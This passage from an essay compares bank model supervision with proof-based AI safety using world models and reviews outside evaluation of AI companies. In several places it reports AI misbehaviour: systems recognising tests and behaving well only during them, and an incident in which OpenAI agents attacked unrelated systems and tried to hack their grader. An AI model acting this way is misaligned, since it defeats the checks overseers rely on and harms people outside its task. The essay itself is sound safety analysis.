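Inspections can also delay better models. European banks need approval before making a major change to a model that sets capital requirements, and the ECB lacked enough staff to handle the requests even before its review began. It combined 81 of the 200 investigations with assessments of changes that banks had asked for. The review created more requests, because correcting a fault can require approval. An average investigation took about 30 weeks, and more than 40% of the resulting orders gave the bank another 12 to 18 months to comply. A known fault could therefore remain in a model for about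 two years, although the ECB usually raised capital requirements in the meantime if the fault made them too low. The ECB has since planned lighter reviews for less important models and encouraged banks to use fewer models.

Bankers complain that model review has become paperwork, and the ECB's findings partly support them. In one of the ECB's examples, a model separates good borrowers from bad ones satisfactorily, but its developers did not fully explain their choice of variables. The bank has to complete the documentation, and the model's estimates stay the same. Orders to complete documentation were common where the law let banks design their own methods.

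The ECB considers written explanations necessary for the sound use of models. A validator cannot easily dispute an assumption that nobody wrote down, and a new team that doesn't know why its predecessors made a choice may repeat an old mistake. But a count of findings that includes missing explanations overstates how many models produced wrong results. American supervisors have moved further towards the bankers' view, and their 2026 guidance no longer calls for a yearly review of every model.

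### Why can nobody count the losses avoided?

Supervisors can show that they found faults, ordered corrections and raised capital requirements, but not how much money this saved. Failures of challenge are much better documented than successes, because a success leaves no large loss to investigate. If a warning persuades a bank to drop a client like Archegos, outsiders may never hear of the warning.

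Researchers would need similar banks whose models nobody had challenged to estimate the savings. The ECB inspected almost every bank under its direct supervision that used its own models for capital, leaving no comparable group. In the United States, the banks that were not subject to the Federal Reserve's tests were mostly smaller and did different kinds of business. Other rules changed during the same years, and governments supported borrowers through the pandemic, so low loan losses in 2020 and 2021 are poor evidence of good models.

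Comparing the same models before and after inspection would also be misleading. The ECB chose some credit models for inspection because they seemed to perform badly. Poor performance in any one year is partly bad luck, so these models would tend to look better the next year even if nobody fixed them.

The ECB spread its inspections over nearly three years, so it could have allowed a fairer comparison by choosing at random which models to inspect first. Researchers could then have compared the forecasts of corrected models with those of models not yet inspected. Supervisors have good reason not to leave an apparently dangerous model in use for an experiment, but they could have randomized the order among models of similar size and quality.

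## What does the banking record imply for world models used to show that AI is safe?

A bank can survive a bad model if it has enough capital to absorb the loss. Some AI safety researchers want to rely on models in situations where a single error could be disastrous. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers use a model of the world in which an AI system acts to prove mathematically that the system will stay within set limits.

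Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that testing alone can justify high confidence, because testers can miss a serious fault. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better civil engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% a decade.

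### A proof inside a model

The proposal has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier is software that proves the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose an AI system controls the heater and cooler of a chemical reactor, and the specification is that the temperature must never exceed 200°C. According to the world model, the heater raises the temperature by at most 3 degrees a minute, the cooler lowers it by at least 8, and disturbances raise it by at most 1. The system heats only at 196 degrees or below and runs the cooler above that.

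The proof has two steps. If the temperature is 196 or less, a minute later it is at most 196 + 3 + 1, or 200. If it is between 196 and 200, the cooler brings it down. A reactor that starts below 200 degrees therefore never exceeds 200. The proof covers every possible sequence of temperatures, which no number of tests could do. The verifier doesn't need to understand how the AI system works, because it can block any instruction to heat when the temperature is above 196 degrees.

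Now suppose a contaminated ingredient can raise the temperature by 6 degrees in a minute. The reactor could then reach 205. The error is in the world model, just as the error in the trading desk's VaR was in its correlation, not its arithmetic. The proof contains no mistake, so checking it again would not help.

The scope for such errors in a world model varies widely with the task. A world model for translating a program from one computer language to another needs little more than the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Dalrymple and colleagues would need a model of the human body for a medical system, and a model of the climate for a system that stabilises it. They expect useful early results from narrow tasks, such as building a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

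AI systems have become much better at writing computer-checked proofs since 2024, which helps with the verifier but not with the world model. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked at the time of the paper, has funded work on the approach through its Safeguarded AI programme.

### How long does a guarantee last?

Dalrymple and colleagues do not expect a perfect world model. They want it to represent its own uncertainty and, where feasible, to err on the side of danger. They also give a simple formula for allowing for its errors. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with a probability of at least

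(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The reactor example shows how quickly this can shrink. Suppose disturbances are independent from minute to minute and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.25 degrees. The world model's limit of 1 degree is then four standard deviations. The table shows the guarantee for this limit and for two limits that are more cautious.

| Assumed limit on disturbances | Heating stops above | Chance of exceeding the limit in a minute | Guarantee for a day | Guarantee for a year |
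|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1°C | 196°C | 1 in 32,000 | 95.5% | almost 0% |
| 1.25°C | 195.75°C | 1 in 3.5 million | 99.96% | 86% |
| 1.5°C | 195.5°C | 1 in 1 billion | over 99.999% | 99.95% |

These are minimum probabilities, and the reactor may be safer, because a large disturbance does harm only when the temperature is close to the cut-off. Still, lowering the cut-off by half a degree turns a worthless one-year guarantee into a strong one.

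The strong guarantee assumes that disturbances follow a normal distribution. Under the fat-tailed Student t distribution from the reverse stress tests, with four degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, a disturbance would exceed 1.5 degrees about once in 1,900 minutes, and the guarantee for a single day would fall to 47%. A developer who quotes 99.95% therefore relies on an assumption about rare events that may be impossible to test with ordinary operating data.

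One objection to the whole approach is that the world is too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system powerful enough to be dangerous would have to plan reliably, so sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This does not quite follow, because a dangerous system could do harm by knowing about a single weakness, while a model used to show safety has to cover all of them. The dangerous system's knowledge might also be in a form that people cannot inspect.

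Their stronger reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. The banking record supports this only in part. OFHEO published its stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but the test's weights still went out of date.

### Who would validate a world model?

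Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on six levels by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The last column of the table adds the closest check that banks use.

| Level | World model | Closest check in banking |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings are opaque | Backtesting and changing the inputs, as with a secret vendor model |
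| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, tested on whether it gives enough weight to models from people, such as published scientific ones | Comparison with a challenger |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | Independent validation |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics | Checking code against its specification |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | None needed |

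Even with a perfect model of physics, developers would have to infer some facts from data, such as the facts about human cells that determine whether a molecule is poisonous.

At level 3, the experts do the job of a bank's validators. An audit of the reactor model would need a chemist who did not build the model and whose pay does not depend on the plant's output. The owner has a reason to prefer a low limit on disturbances, because the reactor can then run hotter and make more product. Silicon Valley Bank had a similar reason to assume its deposits would stay longer. The chemist would also need the power to stop the reactor, or a finding about contaminated ingredients might have no effect.

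Finding enough competent auditors could be harder for a broad world model than for a bank's models. An ECB inspection took a whole team about three months, although it covered only a limited part of one bank's business. Auditing a model of how an AI system might affect hospitals, markets and computer networks would require experts in all three, and someone would have to check how the parts interact. Developers could use AI to do much of the auditing, but an AI auditor trained on largely the same data as the world model might accept the same false assumptions.

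People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could specify a set of actions a person might take, instead of predicting which they will take, and the proof would have to hold for all of them. For the reactor, the set might include an operator opening any valve at any time. The proof may then fail, because some sequence of valve openings would wreck any reactor. The developers would have to exclude that sequence to get their proof, and a validator should ask what stops a real operator from trying it.

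### A second model of the world

A challenger to the reactor's world model could come from a different source than the champion. If a chemist wrote the champion from the laws of heat and chemical reactions, the challenger might be a statistical model fitted to temperature records from older plants. Those records might include a contaminated batch that the chemist never considered.

Such redundancy can be much less effective if failures are even slightly correlated. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a calculation for independent failures, in which two components that each fail once in 1,000 cases fail together only once in a million. With a correlation of only 0.1, both fail about once in 10,000 cases, or 100 times as often, by the formula for correlated misses in the earlier discussion of challenger models. The rarer the failures, the more a small correlation matters. The failures of two world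 models that the same AI system wrote from the same scientific literature could easily have a correlation above 0.1.

A validator could search for plans that are safe according to the champion model but unsafe according to the challenger, and then investigate why. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to compare two proposed specifications in this way, and the same method would suit world models. Until someone resolves a disagreement, the developers could require a plan to be safe according to both models. That would block some safe plans, so they would need to decide beforehand how much lost output they could accept.

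### Searching for harm after the proof succeeds

If the verifier has proved that the reactor cannot exceed 200 degrees in the world model, a reverse stress test inside that model will find no scenario that breaks the limit. Analysts have to look for changes to the model instead. They could ask which of its assumptions, if false of the real reactor, would most plausibly let the temperature pass 200 degrees.

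One answer is a disturbance of slightly more than 1 degree, which plant records might show is fairly common. Others are a broken cooler or a thermometer that reads 5 degrees too low. The analysts can use maintenance records to estimate how likely each one is, then rank them. A proof that fails after a small and plausible change deserves much less confidence than one that survives large changes, even though a verifier would accept both.

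This search covers only assumptions that someone has thought to vary, so, like a bank's reverse stress test, it will miss any cause of harm that nobody included, such as a fire in the next building. It helps to ask people who did not build the model to list possible causes, because the chemist, the maintenance crew and the fire service will each think of different ones.

Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend checking the world model while the system is running, which resembles backtesting. Under the reactor model, the temperature can rise by at most 4 degrees in a minute. If the contaminated ingredient acts when the reactor is at 180 degrees, the temperature jumps to 189, a monitor detects that the model is wrong, and a backup controller turns on the cooler in time. If the ingredient acts at 196 degrees, the temperature reaches 205 before the monitor can respond. Monitoring therefore works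 only when the first sign of an error comes before the harm.

The last banking tool is a limit that doesn't depend on the model, such as a leverage requirement. Similarly, a relief valve that opens under high pressure will protect a reactor even if the world model is wrong about what caused the pressure. Dalrymple and colleagues favour several layers of protection, including remote kill switches and hardware that works only in certain places or for a limited time. The Federal Reserve similarly warns banks that material model risk can remain even after rigorous validation, and suggests supplementing a model's results with other analysis.

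### An optimiser does not test at random

Suppose a world model treats one plan in 1,000 as safe when it is dangerous. If a validator tests 1,000 plans chosen at random, the chance of missing the error is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. With 3,000 tests it falls to 5%. Validators can easily run that many simulated tests, provided they can tell which plans are dangerous without relying on the world model.

An AI system that searches for the best plan chooses the highest-scoring one that the verifier approves. Making a plan safe usually reduces its performance, as when the reactor has to run below its most productive temperature. A dangerous plan that the verifier wrongly approves avoids that loss, so it may score higher than any safe plan. If wrongly approved plans always score highest, the system will choose one whenever it finds one.

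| Plans the system compares | Chance that it chooses a dangerous plan |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The world model is equally accurate in every row. A system that compares more plans is more likely to find its error, even without intending to deceive. Traders had a similar effect when they bought positions whose risk their bank's VaR understated.

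The table shows the worst case. If wrongly approved plans scored no better than the rest, the system would choose a dangerous one only 0.1% of the time, however many it compared. The result depends on whether wrongly approved plans score higher, so a validator should concentrate on approved plans that are unusually productive. Similarly, a developer who estimates the ε in (1 − ε)ⁿ from ordinary operation may find that it is much larger in the situations an optimiser chooses.

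Dalrymple and colleagues recognise a related danger in specifications. A measure that usually tracks harm can stop doing so once a system optimises for it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. They therefore want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimising further. The same idea could apply to the task. A reactor's controller has less reason to exploit errors if it is told to make ten tonnes of product a day than if it is told to make as much as possible.

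Validators can also use optimisers. Several of the testing methods that Dalrymple and colleagues list use software that adapts test inputs to make a system fail. This should expose far more errors than random tests, but the validator has to search about as well as the system it is checking. If the system can compare a million plans and the validator only 10,000, the validator may miss errors that the system will find.

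A system might even attack the check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic describes an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that was supposed to evaluate their performance. A world model for such agents would have to include the verifier, the computer it runs on and the people who can change it, because the agents might affect all of them.

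### Can AI developers learn from their errors as banks do?

Banks backtest their VaR against about 250 trading days a year. The reactor's world model could be tested more often, because it makes a prediction every minute, or 525,600 a year. Even that is too few to confirm from experience that failures are very rare. To be 95% confident that disturbances exceed the limit less than once in a billion minutes, the owner would need about 3 billion minutes with no such disturbance. That would take one reactor about 5,700 years, or 1,000 identical reactors almost six years.

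Some claims about AI cannot be checked against a series of outcomes. For example, a developer cannot test whether a system will seize control of the company's computers by waiting to see how often it does. Developers can study milder events, such as a system exceeding its permissions in a test, but they have to assume that mild and severe failures have similar causes. Banks faced the same difficulty before 2007, when they could learn little about large mortgage losses from years of small ones.

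Supervisors can also compare banks with one another. The ECB had scenarios from 110 banks in 2026, and unusual ones stood out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a rare AI equivalent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, assessed the risks from misbehaving AI agents inside four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Four companies are too few to establish what is normal. If all four rely on similar training methods, they may also share the same faults.

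Most bank errors are survivable. JPMorgan stayed in business after its losses on credit derivatives, and the banking system survived the 2008 crisis, so supervisors could rewrite their rules afterwards. The validator of a world model may have to find a catastrophic error before it causes any harm. AI developers have some survivable errors to learn from, though. Amodei describes the damage from the OpenAI incident as minimal but worries that a more capable group of agents could have caused a catastrophe.

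AI developers also lack an equivalent of capital. A bank's capital absorbs a loss whether it comes from bad mortgages, a fraud or a mistake in a spreadsheet. A margin of safety usually protects against only one kind of error; running the reactor five degrees cooler, for example, does not prevent a leak. Limits on what a system can reach, and for how long, are closer to capital because they reduce the harm from many causes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a fixed period and moving it to a safe mode if it fails verification at the end. A shorter period also makes the proof easier and, as the reactor table shows, the guarantee stronger.

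AI developers have some advantages over banks. They can run a system through the same simulated situation a million times, while no bank can rerun the economy with a different mortgage market. A verifier can also cover every case in a model, whereas a bank's validators can only sample. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost of verification to fall once developers have reusable specifications and tools. For a machine in a closed building with well-understood physics, a proof might justify more confidence than any bank has in its VaR.

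### Outside review of AI companies

AI companies mostly defend the safety of their models with written arguments and test results rather than proofs about a world model. Outsiders have begun to review these arguments, and their experience gives some idea of whether a validator of a world model would have the independence, competence and influence that effective challenge requires.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case on a series of claims, many of them expressed in words such as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". One is that the company has considered enough of the ways its models could cause harm. An omitted risk factor would undermine this claim. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It also had Claude, its own AI model, review the assessment. That review may catch mistakes, but it is no more independent than a bank model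 developer's check of their own model.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion on misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had indeed been low in July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training. A bank with a poor model can likewise be safe because its portfolio is small, but that protection disappears as the portfolio grows.

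Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could criticise the report's argument but not investigate for themselves.

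### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September, Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei cites a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models, makes the practical case for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that examining the finished model could not have caught the OpenAI incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. The risk can also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. A bank validator who looked only at a finished VaR formula would have missed JPMorgan's manual copying between spreadsheets for much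 the same reason.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR staff this access. It said evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Six METR employees received access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR published its first results from the closer access on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The disagreement resembles a dispute over whether a bank has breached a risk limit, except that METR cannot make Anthropic reduce its risk.

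Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning. In its accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers advance faster. This is a serious reason, because publishing the details might increase the risk that the assessment was supposed to measure. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to trust its judgement.

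OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's access.

### Doubts about the comparison with bank supervisors

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it lacks the independence and staff to be one and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks accountants' conflict-of-interest rules would probably disqualify METR.

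The objection about authority is the most serious for the banking comparison. The OCC can withdraw its approval of a bank's market-risk model or demand more capital, and for years the Federal Reserve could block a bank's dividend. METR can publish criticism, which may embarrass a company but does not oblige it to act. But Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had legal authority and knew about many of the bank's problems, and they still acted too slowly to prevent its failure.

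In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was leading the race it proposed to slow while preparing to sell shares to the public. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published later, partly answers this by outlining legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block risky training. Evaluators backed by a regulator would have more influence than those a company can ask to leave. But a company that helps write the rules might still shape them to suit itself, as banks did with some of their models.

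US bank supervisors have not settled how their methods apply to AI, and their 2026 guidance on models excludes generative and agentic systems. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra raises the more basic problem that AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly, whereas later losses can contradict a bank's VaR. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a company may have trained its models to do well on the available tests.

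Cotra, who contributed to METR's investigation of the OpenAI incident, therefore thinks that outside evaluators should focus on producing new evidence rather than checking existing claims. She also thinks they should publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. A formal world model would help with the vagueness, because whoever writes it would have to make claims as definite as the reactor's limit of 1 degree. It would also need the openness Cotra asks for, because if the company redacted the limit, no outside chemist could point out that a contaminated ingredient might cause the reactor to exceed it.
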